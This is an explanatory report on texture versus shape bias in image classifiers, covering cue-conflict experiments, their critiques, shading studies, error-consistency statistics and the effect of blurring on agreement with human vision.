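# Should machine vision be made to see objects as people do?

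## What would it mean for a machine to see as people do?

Machine vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to interpret images, for example to find the animal in a photograph, the sign beside a road or the tumour in a scan. The basic program is the image classifier, which gives a picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier learns from examples, and it can become very accurate while relying on features that people hardly notice. Some researchers want to build models that rely on the same features as people, above all the shape of objects.

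People recognise a Sphynx cat in a photograph even though it has no fur, because its ears, muzzle, legs and tail have the form and arrangement of a cat's. A model that had learned to tell animals apart by skin and fur could mistake it for an elephant, because its skin is bare, wrinkled and often grey. The perception researcher Arryn Robbins, who gives this example in *AI's vision problem*, expects many vision systems to make this mistake but reports no test on photographs of Sphynx cats.

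In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) altered a photograph of a tabby cat, keeping the cat's shape but replacing its fur with the texture of elephant skin. They ran both images through ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time. Its top answer for the original photograph was "tabby cat", at 71.1%. For the altered image, it assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving about 0.1% for all other labels, including every kind of cat.

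In this report, a *feature* is a pattern in an image that a model or a person uses to decide what the image shows. (Geirhos and colleagues use "feature" only for what a network has learned and call a property of the object a "cue", which is why experiments that set shape against texture are called "cue-conflict" experiments.) *Shape* is the outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. It includes edges inside the silhouette, such as the line of a cat's jaw against its neck, which a black cut-out would not show. *Global shape* is the whole outline, and *local shape* is a short stretch of edge or a single part, such as one pointed ear.

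*Texture* is the fine, repeated detail of a surface, such as fur, weave or grain. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so that one piece looks much like the next. The line between shape and texture then depends on scale, since one bottle has a shape but many bottles side by side make a texture. *Colour* is separate from both. A plain red wall has colour but no texture, and a black-and-white photograph keeps texture and shape. Colour matters less to this dispute. When the same team removed it from 160 photographs of ordinary objects, people and networks recognised the objects about as well as before.

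### How a classifier learns

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network ResNet-50 usually takes images 224 pixels square, or 150,528 numbers, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines them and passes on the results. Near the end, the network produces a much shorter list of 2,048 numbers, called the image's *representation*. Similar images get similar lists. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes each list as a point in space, with two sheep close together and a sheep and a cake far apart. A last layer turns the representation into a probability for every label.

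Training begins with random weights and a large set of photographs that people have labelled. For each photograph, the program computes an error, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.25 for a picture of a cat, the error is 1.39; at 0.9 it is 0.11. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes these changes, takes the next batch of photographs and repeats, often for millions of steps.

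The only outside inputs to this process are the pixels and the label, and −ln p has no term for outlines, parts or surfaces. Suppose that every cat in the training photographs has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. Weights that respond to the outline and weights that respond to the fur can then reach the same low error, and the error alone gives no reason to prefer either. A classifier needs only some pattern that leads to the right word. Robbins contrasts this with how people learn what an elephant is, along with its size, habitat and relation to other animals.

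A *human-aligned feature* is a pattern that both a model and people use to tell the same things apart. A *machine-optimal feature* is a pattern that raises a model's accuracy most on data like its training data, whether or not people use it. A pattern can be both, as wheels might be for recognizing cars.

A cat's outline and fur may no longer appear together when the images change. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. A picture of a hairless cat is a small example, since it shows the outline without the fur. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Robbins describes a model for medical scans that learns to associate disease with the source of an image instead of with the visible signs of the disease. Such a model could score well until it was given scans from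 another source. Shape is not always the more reliable feature under a distribution shift, however. A photograph of only a cat's flank shows the fur but not the outline.

Designers who care which solution training reaches have to supply the preference themselves. They can change the pictures so that one of the features no longer predicts the label. Or they can use *regularisation*, an addition to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Usually the program minimises the error plus λR, where R is a penalty, for instance on large weights, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A penalty for departing from human judgements would have the same form. If λ is large enough, training will also favour solutions that have a smaller penalty but fit the labels less well, so adding the penalty can reduce accuracy.

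### What people go by when they name things

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed young children a small blue wooden object, roughly U-shaped, and told them, "This is a dax." Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the seven objects the children saw next. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some had the same size but were cloth or sponge, and some matched the dax in size and texture but not in shape. The children had to say which of these were daxes too. According to the summary in *Known and Novel Noun Extensions* (Yoshida and Smith, 2003), they gave the name to everything with the dax's shape, even when it was metal mesh instead of wood, or a hundred times the size.

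Psychologists call this tendency the *shape bias*. Machine vision researchers later used the term for the share of cue-conflict images that a model classifies by shape, out of those it classifies by either shape or texture.

In the review *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Linda Smith, concede that the first experiments had sample sizes and statistical tests that would not meet present standards. They base their case for the shape bias on the thirty years of work that followed. The size of a child's spoken vocabulary predicts the bias better than age does, and when experimenters taught young children to attend to shape earlier than usual, the children learned new nouns faster outside the laboratory. Around their first birthday, children rely more on single parts, such as whiskers or wheels. They start to use whole three-dimensional shape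 closer to age two.

Yoshida and Smith favour the view that children learn to attend to shape. A child learns that balls are round and that cups are cup-shaped. Since most early nouns cover things of similar shape, the child then concludes that names in general go with shapes. *To have and to hold* reports that others credit children with knowledge of what things are for and what is essential to them. On either account, attention to shape is part of naming objects, so it should weaken where shape is a poor guide to the name.

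The properties children use to extend a new word depend on the kind of thing it names and on the word's grammar. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, taught two-year-olds new words for unfamiliar solid objects and non-solid substances. The children extended the object words by shape and number, but ignored both for the substances. By age three, children extend a new adjective by colour or texture, a result from Landau's group that Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992) summarise. Smith, Jones and Landau (1996), reviewing earlier experiments in *Naming in young children*, note that children start to attend to an object's texture and colour when it has eyes. Kucker and colleagues report that three-year-olds learning English match such animal-like things on several properties, including shape and texture. Children learning Japanese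 already combine these two at age two.

Yoshida and Smith showed that a single word can change how much children attend to an object's shape. They gave 20 English-speaking and 20 Japanese-speaking children, most of them between two and three, objects of ambiguous form, such as a green lump of clay that could be called an egg or a pickle. Eggs share a shape, while pickles vary more in shape but share a colour. Adults also judged colour or material important for towels, blankets, paper and pumpkins, among other things. The children attended more to shape when the object was given a name like "egg". *Beyond the Shape of Things* reports that older children and adults put an object's function above its shape when they know the function.

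"Human-like" therefore can't mean "shape only". A model that ignored texture would differ from people on cheese, sand and cloth, and to some extent on animals. Whether models perceive texture itself as people do is a separate and less settled question. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) begin *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* by observing that the known agreement between networks and human vision may not extend beyond the usual tests of object recognition.

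### Same features, same errors, same similarities

"Seeing as people do" can mean at least three things: a model might use the same features as people, make the same errors, or judge the same things to be similar.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing only that feature and checking whether the model's answer changes, as with the cat in elephant skin.

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on different images. *Error consistency* measures how much more their errors overlap than their accuracies would produce by chance. Suppose a person and a model each label 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 images and both wrong on about 4, so chance alone would make them match on about 68. They would match on all 100 if they failed on the same 20 images, and on only 60 if they failed on separate sets of 20.

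To compare judgements of similarity, researchers often show three pictures and ask which one does not belong. Lampinen and Greff report that people and models both remove the birthday cake from a set with a tapir and a sheep. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people remove the starfish, but most of the vision models remove the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute this to superficial features such as background colour and texture. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which a model and people find the same things similar, and some researchers now try to raise it by training models on human answers to such questions.

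A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Robbins points out that a system that goes by shape, as people do, might still mistake the hairless cat for a tiger because their builds are similar, an error people would not make. A person and a model might also make the same error for different reasons. Both might take a rabbit-shaped slipper for a rabbit, the person because of its outline and the model because of its plush. Nor does labelling objects correctly guarantee that a model sees the similarities between them that people do. Lampinen and Greff mention systems that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but may still miss what a car has in common with an aeroplane.

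A model's representations can also contain information that its decisions make little use of. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes how much shape information a network's representation contains from how much that information contributes to the label. A network may represent the cat's outline and still label the image by the skin. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (2023), a review by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, describes a comparison in which most vision models agreed poorly with human similarity judgements, but a simple linear re-weighting of their representations could close much of the gap. The review also cites work from 2021 in which the better object recognisers often agreed less with human judgements, and warns that closer representational alignment does not always bring more human-like behaviour.

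How people group objects depends on the task. Smith and colleagues note that the young children who extend names by shape show no such systematic preference when an experimenter asks only which things are alike, without naming any. In Robbins's example, adults group a coffee mug with other drinkware when they fill a cupboard and with anything of the right size when they pack a box. A claim that a model sees as people do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task.

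Representational alignment also differs from *value alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A surveillance system could sort faces and objects exactly as a person would and still serve a purpose that its subjects abhor. A crop-inspection system could do what the farmer wants by detecting disease from leaf textures that no farmer has ever noticed. Robbins hopes that progress on representational alignment will be a step towards solving the wider problem of value alignment, but success at one does not entail success at the other.

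The question is whether designers should constrain vision models to rely on the features people use, above all shape, even when other features predict the training labels as well or better. Lampinen and Greff, like Robbins, favour closer alignment and expect it to make models more reliable when conditions change. The opposing view is that a feature that predicts the label is evidence, whether or not people can see it, and that a designer who wants reliability should test for it directly instead of imitating human vision. On a third view, the answer depends on how far the images are likely to differ from the training data, how serious a mistake would be, and whether people have to anticipate, check or work beside the machine.

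## Do neural networks recognise objects by texture?

The case for making vision models rely on shape rests largely on a 2018 finding that the image classifiers of the time recognised objects by texture, while people recognised them by shape. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures to measure this difference, including the cat in elephant skin. These pictures are now so widely used that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, call them the de facto standard, although they think the pictures measure the difference badly.

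### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos's team first removed the texture from 160 photographs of objects by turning them into black silhouettes and into drawings of the objects' edges. People recognised both far better than networks did. But the networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and had probably seen very few drawings, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. The team therefore wanted pictures with the surface detail of a photograph, in which shape and texture suggested different answers.

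They made these by *style transfer*, which repaints one picture with the surface of another. The method uses a network that has already learned to classify photographs. Each layer of the network contains many filters, which respond to patterns such as a diagonal edge or a patch of wrinkles. Let F_ik be the response of filter i at position k. For the photograph of the cat, the program records these responses position by position, which preserves where the ears and legs are. For the elephant skin it records only the sums

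G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

which measure how strongly filters i and j respond together over the whole image. The sums describe the wrinkles but not their location. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image, step by step, until its F values resemble the cat's and its G values resemble the skin's.

The shapes came from the 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle, chair and truck. The textures came from 48 other images, three per category, which showed patches of skin or fur for animals and often many copies of the object side by side for man-made things. The team kept only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly, so that a wrong answer to a combined picture could not be due to a network misclassifying the originals.

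Ten people saw all 1,280 pictures. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds according to the paper's appendix, or 300 according to its main text. A patch of visual noise followed, to limit further processing in the brain, and the person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told to choose the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer.

The four networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each produced probabilities for ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the team translated these into the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat". Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

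### What the shape bias leaves out

These percentages are shape biases. For an observer who names n_s pictures by shape and n_t by texture,

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match a picture's shape or its texture. Suppose a model sees 1,200 pictures and names 300 by shape, 100 by texture and 800 by neither. Its shape bias is 300/400, or 75%, although it named only a quarter of the pictures by shape. In a similar example from Kim and colleagues, a model that names 8% of pictures by shape and 2% by texture gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%.

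Many real answers match neither shape nor texture, so the formula leaves them out. Geirhos's team note that a substantial fraction of their pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith used a 1,200-picture version of the set in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* and published the shape and texture counts separately. Their ordinary ResNet-50 named 11.7% of the pictures by shape, 48.4% by texture and 39.9% by neither, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%.

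The score also depends on which labels are allowed. When Kim's team limited the labels, the CNNs they tested named the shape in 20% of the pictures on average and the texture in 30%. When any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels could count as the answer, the figures fell to 4% and 21%. This makes the networks look more biased towards texture, but about three-quarters of their answers then matched neither the shape nor the texture.

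### Whole outlines and pieces of outline

A low shape bias does not show which part of the shape a network failed to use. Baker, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They first showed VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, 40 silhouettes filled with the surface of another object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples.

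The network's first choice matched the shape in 5 of the 40 images and the texture in 4. The formula for shape bias counts only those nine images, so it gives 56%, even though the network identified the shape in only one image in eight. For an aeroplane covered in otter fur, its top three guesses were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

When the team compared only the probabilities of the two relevant labels, the label matching the shape was more probable for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but for only 3 of the 20 animals. They suggest several reasons. Texture is a better guide to animals, because a leopard's coat varies little while a sofa can have any upholstery. Animals also change their outline as they move. Many tools have a single distinctive part, such as the claw of a hammer, while animals differ more in their proportions.

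To test the effects of overall shape and local edges separately, Baker's team altered six black silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognise, including a camel, a violin and a warplane. In one version they cut each silhouette into parts and rearranged them, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. In the other they kept the overall shape but made the edges jagged, like saw teeth. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five guesses for five of the six rearranged silhouettes and none of the saw-toothed ones.

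People did the reverse. With one second to look, ten students recognised 92% of the saw-toothed objects. Another ten recognised only about a quarter of the scrambled ones (the paper gives both 28% and 23%).

Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks have access to local edges but not to global shape. Six silhouettes and one network are weak evidence that they have no access at all. The saw-teeth also added a new pattern as well as removing local edges. VGG-19's guesses for these pictures included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, so the jagged edge may have misled it by resembling curly fur. Still, the results for the scrambled objects are hard to explain if the network needed the whole outline.

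### Training can change the preference

CNNs can learn to classify images by shape. Hermann and colleagues trained some copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 to label pictures by shape and others to label them by texture, using pictures in which the two suggested different answers. In one set, each picture showed a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, so "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The preference for texture must therefore come largely from something in ordinary ImageNet training.

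Networks rely on texture partly because of how programmers crop the training photographs. In standard training, the program takes a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A crop labelled "cat" may therefore show only part of the cat's flank and not its outline. When Hermann's team used crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

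Random cropping is a form of *augmentation*, the practice of altering training images to make them more varied. Other alterations make texture less useful. The team distorted the colours of some photographs, blurred some and added noise to some, which together raised the shape bias to 36.1%. Larger crops, more frequent alterations and longer training raised it to 62.2%. The final network named 38.3% of the conflict pictures by shape, over three times as many as before, and named half as many by texture. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

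The *training objective*, the task a network is trained to do, mattered less. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell how far a photograph had been rotated, then retrained its last part on the usual labels. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a network trained on labels throughout. But it named only slightly more of the pictures by shape, 14.2% against 13.5%. Its bias was higher almost entirely because it named fewer pictures by texture, 29.8% against 48.2%, so the shape bias alone overstates how much the new objective improved the network's ability to recognise objects by shape.

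Another objective, SimCLR, trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same photograph. It produced a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 40.4% for ordinary training on labels with the same alterations. This suggests that the alterations affected shape bias more than the objective did.

Hermann's team also measured how much shape information such networks contain by fitting a simple classifier to the values in one of a trained network's later layers, without changing the network's weights. Using ResNet-50, they recovered the shape in a conflict picture 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time, where guessing would give 6.25%. With AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they recovered shape more often than texture, 77.9% against 65.6%. Both networks lost some of this shape information in the layers that followed.

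### Objections to the pictures and the icons

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) directly challenged the 2018 result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They argue that the experiment's design pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape.

Critics object that the textures were not pure. A picture with the shape of a boat and the "texture" of a chair contains visible pieces of chair, because style transfer copies colours and short contours along with the surface. Geirhos's choice of source images made this likely, since an image of many small bottles contains many small bottle outlines. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised a chair's parts by their local shape, but the scoring would still count its answer as based on texture.

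The texture also fills the whole picture. When an aeroplane is combined with the texture of a clock, the aeroplane takes up only part of the image, while bits of clock cover the sky around it. CNNs combine evidence from all positions, so they receive more evidence for "clock" than for "aeroplane". Style transfer tends to produce this imbalance because the sums G_ij do not record where the object ends.

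The objection about people is that the response screen may have favoured shape. Its 16 icons were simple silhouettes, so someone unsure what to click could have matched the outline in the picture to the outline on an icon.

People may also have ignored some textures because they could not identify them. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape in some conflict pictures and the texture in others, the participants agreed much more about the shapes (0.73) than the textures (0.29), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Part of the 95.9% could therefore reflect difficulty identifying textures rather than a preference for shape over a texture they had recognised.

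Burgert and colleagues also point out that a conflict picture shows which cue a model follows when two disagree. In an ordinary photograph the cues agree, and the model may depend heavily on one that it would not follow in a conflict.

### Removing one cue at a time

They instead weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They took 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each photograph. To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling a 6×6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, disrupted local shape as well. A *bilateral filter*, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares strong edges, reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour.

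Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from an alphabetical list of words instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". For each alteration, the measure is

accuracy kept = accuracy on the altered photographs / accuracy on the originals.

For example, an older ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the originals correctly and about 26% of those cut into 6×6 tiles, so it kept 28% of its accuracy. The "modern" ResNet-50 in the table has the same structure and number of weights, but its makers trained it for longer, with stronger regularisation and more augmentation. CLIP is a larger model that learned by matching images to their captions.

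| Accuracy kept | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Older ResNet-50 | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| Modern ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert's team conclude that the older network depended mainly on local shape, because shuffling small tiles of the image reduced its accuracy far more than smoothing surfaces did. Better training removed much of that dependence without changing the network's structure, but this did not hold for every network. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other CNNs, kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

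CLIP came closest to people, and the team suggest that learning from captions encourages human-like features. The evidence for captions in particular is weaker, because DeiT, a model of the same size that learned from labels, kept 73.0% under the same disruption, less than three points below CLIP.

The comparison between columns is uneven because the alterations removed different proportions of each cue, as the team found using standard measures of fine detail and of edges. The 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the measured shape, while the bilateral filter, at almost the same setting as in the main experiment, left about 52% of the measured texture. A network would naturally lose more when an alteration removes four-fifths of one cue than when it removes half of another. The figures of 28% and 80% therefore can't establish that the older ResNet-50 needed shape more than texture.

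Comparisons within a column are safer, because people and networks were tested on the same alteration. Smoothing the texture reduced people's accuracy by 2.1% and the older ResNet-50's by 20.5%. On this evidence, the older network depended on texture more than people do, which is closer to the 2018 claim than the title of Burgert's paper suggests. CLIP's accuracy fell by 5.1%, much closer to the result for people.

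Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no alteration isolates a cue completely. Shuffling leaves some shape and adds straight edges where the tiles meet, and smoothing can leave detail that still looks like texture. Some modern training methods blank out squares of each photograph, which may prepare a model specifically for shuffled tiles. Short exposures and a fixed list of 16 answers are also unlike everyday seeing. The results hold for photographs of common objects, but in the same paper, models for medical images depended more on colour and models for satellite images more on texture.

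### Showing shape and texture separately

REFINED-BIAS, a test that Kim and colleagues published in March 2026, changed both the pictures and the scoring. It replaces conflict pictures with ones that show either a shape without its usual texture or a texture without an outline. People recognise ten of its categories chiefly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten chiefly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The team made 300 pictures for each category, and people checked every one. When the team asked participants to name the cues, agreement was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

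For each picture the team finds the rank r of the correct label in the model's full list of 1,000. It then averages 1/r over all N pictures of a kind:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i.

If the correct label ranks first, second and fourth for three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. A model gets separate scores for shape and texture, so a model that is good at both no longer looks the same as one that is poor at both. The team also reports a *preference*, one sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

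An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old conflict pictures and 0.49 on the new ones. The second score means it could use shape or texture about equally well when they were shown separately.

The two tests also gave different results when the team deliberately degraded the networks by storing their numbers at lower and lower precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. On the conflict pictures, the networks' preference for shape rose, as though they had become more like people. On the new pictures, their sensitivity to both shape and texture fell, which is more believable for a network that is losing its abilities.

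Some of the evidence for the new test is circular. Kim's team decided in advance which training methods should increase the preference for shape, then counted the test as valid because its results matched. For example, they assumed that *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to withstand tiny misleading changes to its images, should favour neither cue. Networks trained this way shifted clearly towards shape on the conflict pictures but not on the new ones. That shift might still be real.

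The shape and texture scores also come from different categories, so a model that recognises hourglasses better than strawberries would appear to rely more on shape. The team say that traces of shape remain in their textures, that more categories are needed, and that their shape pictures may not fully capture three-dimensional form.

### Shading and shadows

That last gap matters because people see objects as solid shapes, not flat outlines. Shading shows where a surface curves, and one part of an object often casts a shadow on another. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) tested what these cues add. They took 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, including elephants, butterflies, mugs and telephones, and rendered each from 12 directions with white surfaces on a black background. They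 then multiplied the brightness of each pixel by the colours of a texture from another object. This produced, for instance, an elephant with a butterfly's texture but an elephant's shading. A second set of images had the same outlines and textures but no shading.

The team tested two transformers, a ViT and a Swin, and three ResNet-50s trained in different ways. Transformers are models that learn which parts of an image to relate to one another. Without shading, the networks named 35% of the pictures by shape and 27% by texture on average, a shape bias of 56%. With shading they named 46% by shape and 19% by texture, and the shape bias rose to 70%. Some of the texture bias in earlier experiments may therefore have come from pictures that left out much of the shape.

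Even without shading, the ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on Cutler's pictures, compared with 22% for the same type of network on Geirhos's. A ResNet-50 trained partly on stylised images, a method meant to strengthen shape bias, differed from the ordinary one by only two points. In Cutler's pictures the texture stops at the object's edge, so the rise from 22% to 56% fits Burgert's objection about backgrounds. The two sets also differ in their categories and in how their makers applied the textures, and any of these differences could contribute to the rise.

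People were still far better than the networks at naming shapes. A group of 125 students named the shape correctly 87% of the time without shading and 92% with it, and named the texture correctly 56% of the time without shading. They answered by pressing keys, so silhouettes on buttons can't explain their advantage with shape. Their task differed from the networks' because they knew which cue to name and could look for as long as they liked. But only about 61% of the networks' answers matched either the shape or the texture, so people would still have done better at naming shapes even if every texture answer from the networks had counted as correct.

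Cutler's team also compared usual views, from the front or the side, with unusual ones in which the object faces away. People scored 95% on usual views with or without shading, but shading raised their score on unusual views from 85% to 94%. It raised the networks' scores by 12 points on usual views and 8 on unusual ones. The team infers that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern that resembles their training photographs.

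The inference is plausible but uncertain. People were already at 95% in usual views, which left little room to improve, so their larger gain in unusual views was partly to be expected. The networks had plenty of room to improve in both. Three of the five networks share one structure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The same team retrained only the last layer of ViT to classify these objects by shape. Its accuracy on shaded pictures rose from 62% to almost 98%, though this final figure is inflated because most of the test pictures had also been used in training. Even so, retraining the last layer cannot create new features in the earlier ones, so ViT, like Hermann's networks, already represented much of the shape but had given it too little weight.

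### Preference and reliance

The results for people show most clearly why these experiments disagree. In Geirhos's conflict pictures, people named the shape almost every time. In Burgert's photographs, they lost only 3.5% of their accuracy when the 3×3 shuffle broke up the whole outline. The first result therefore does not measure how much people need global shape to recognise an ordinary photograph. If it did, the shuffle should have lowered their accuracy far more.

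Suppose an observer names a cat by its outline whenever there is one, and by its fur otherwise. Shown a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin, this observer always says "cat", so its shape bias is 100%. It also names an ordinary cat correctly when the outline is scrambled or the fur is smoothed away, because it can use the other cue. Since its accuracy never drops, by Burgert's measure it relies on neither cue, although it uses both and strongly prefers the outline.

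A model's *preference* is the cue it follows when two cues disagree. Its *reliance* on a cue is how much its accuracy depends on having that cue in images where the two would normally agree. Neither can be calculated from the other. The sensitivity that Kim's team measure is different from both, since a model may be able to recognise an hourglass from its shape alone and still use another cue in a full photograph.

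The 2018 result therefore shows a preference for texture on those pictures, where CNNs trained in the usual way on ImageNet mostly gave the texture's label. It does not show that they lacked shape information or that they relied mainly on texture in ordinary photographs. Which test a designer needs depends on the failure they expect. If fog or a poor camera will blur surfaces, the designer needs to know how much accuracy the model keeps without texture. If someone may paint a van to look like a brick wall, the test needs to measure which label the model gives when shape and texture conflict.

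## How closely does the vision of current models match ours?

The networks that relied on texture in 2018 are now old. Newer ones have many more weights and learn from far more images, often with captions. If greater accuracy made models see more as people do, designers could wait for better models instead of imposing a constraint. Some recent tests support this idea and others contradict it, largely because they measure different kinds of similarity to human vision.

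One common test is *model-vs-human*, a set of 17 experiments that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021. People and models sort the same images into 16 everyday categories, and people see each image for 200 milliseconds. Twelve of the experiments distort photographs, for example by adding noise or inverting the colours. The other five use sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylised pictures and cue-conflict images. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to compare models with people on accuracy, shape bias and error consistency.

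### Agreement beyond chance

Error consistency is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Here p_obs is the observed agreement, the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. The chance agreement, p_exp, is the share on which they would match if their errors were unrelated. For observers with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

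In the earlier example, the person and the model each label 80 of 100 images correctly, so p_exp is 0.68. If they fail on the same 20 images, κ is 1. If they are both right or both wrong on 68 images, κ is 0. If they fail on separate sets of 20, they are both right on 60 images and never both wrong, so κ is (0.60 − 0.68)/0.32, or −0.25.

Without the correction for chance agreement, any two accurate observers would seem similar. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time match on 90.5% of images by chance, so if they actually match on 92%, κ is only 0.16. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time match on 52% by chance. If they actually match on 76%, κ is 0.50, although their raw agreement is lower than the first pair's.

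However, kappa can reach 1 only if both observers are equally accurate. Suppose a person gets 72% of the images right and a model gets 90%. Even if the person also failed on every image the model got wrong, the two would be both right or both wrong on only 82% of the images, and kappa would be 0.44. If the model made no errors, kappa would be 0. The highest possible kappa therefore falls as a model becomes more accurate than people, whatever features the model uses.

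People don't fail on exactly the same images either. Wolff and colleagues report that the average error consistency between two people is 0.43. A model could in principle score higher than that, because it could make only the errors that many people share, while each person also makes some of their own.

### Blurring the picture

By 2023, Imagen, a Google program that makes pictures from written descriptions, had the most human-like scores. Imagen learned to remove noise from images, so researchers can use it as a classifier by adding noise to a photograph, having it remove the noise once for each possible label, and choosing the label that gives the best reconstruction. It had a shape bias of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for people, and an error consistency with people of 0.31, the highest of any model up to then.

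Imagen's *generative* training, in which a model learns to produce images, seemed a likely cause of its humanlike errors. Ordinary classifiers have *discriminative* training, in which they learn only to tell labels apart. If generative training made a model err as people do, that would hint that the human brain also uses an internal model of how things look to recognise objects.

Wolff's team noticed something more mundane. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64×64 pixels, while the classifiers it competed with received 224×224. Shrinking a picture merges neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail such as fur but keeps the broad outline. (Engineers call such an operation a low-pass filter, because it lets through only patterns that change slowly across the image.)

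To test whether resolution alone could produce Imagen's scores, the team used a version of CLIP, the caption-trained model, which had no generative training. They shrank or blurred its test images without retraining it. The blur replaced each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with a width (standard deviation) of 2.5 pixels.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
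|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64×64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

With blurred images, CLIP overtook Imagen on error consistency and closed half of the remaining gap between Imagen and people. Low resolution is therefore enough to produce scores like Imagen's. These results leave little for generative training to explain, though it might still add something, and a full test would also need a generative classifier that works on sharp images.

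Blurring raised shape bias and error consistency in almost every model the team tried, including CLIP as well as ResNets and transformers trained on labels. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 with a slightly stronger blur. Earlier researchers had retrained a ResNet-50 on images with noise like that in Imagen's training, and it reached only 0.78.

Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it gives the model roughly the picture that people in the experiment saw. The optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing weaken fine detail, and weaken it more when a picture appears only briefly. Vision scientists describe this loss with the *contrast sensitivity function*, which relates the fineness of a striped pattern to the contrast a person needs to see it. The team calculated this function for pictures of the size used in the experiment, shown for 200 milliseconds.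 A blur of about 2.5 pixels fitted it best, the same width that gave CLIP its highest error consistency. Filtering the images with the human function itself gave an error consistency of 0.365.

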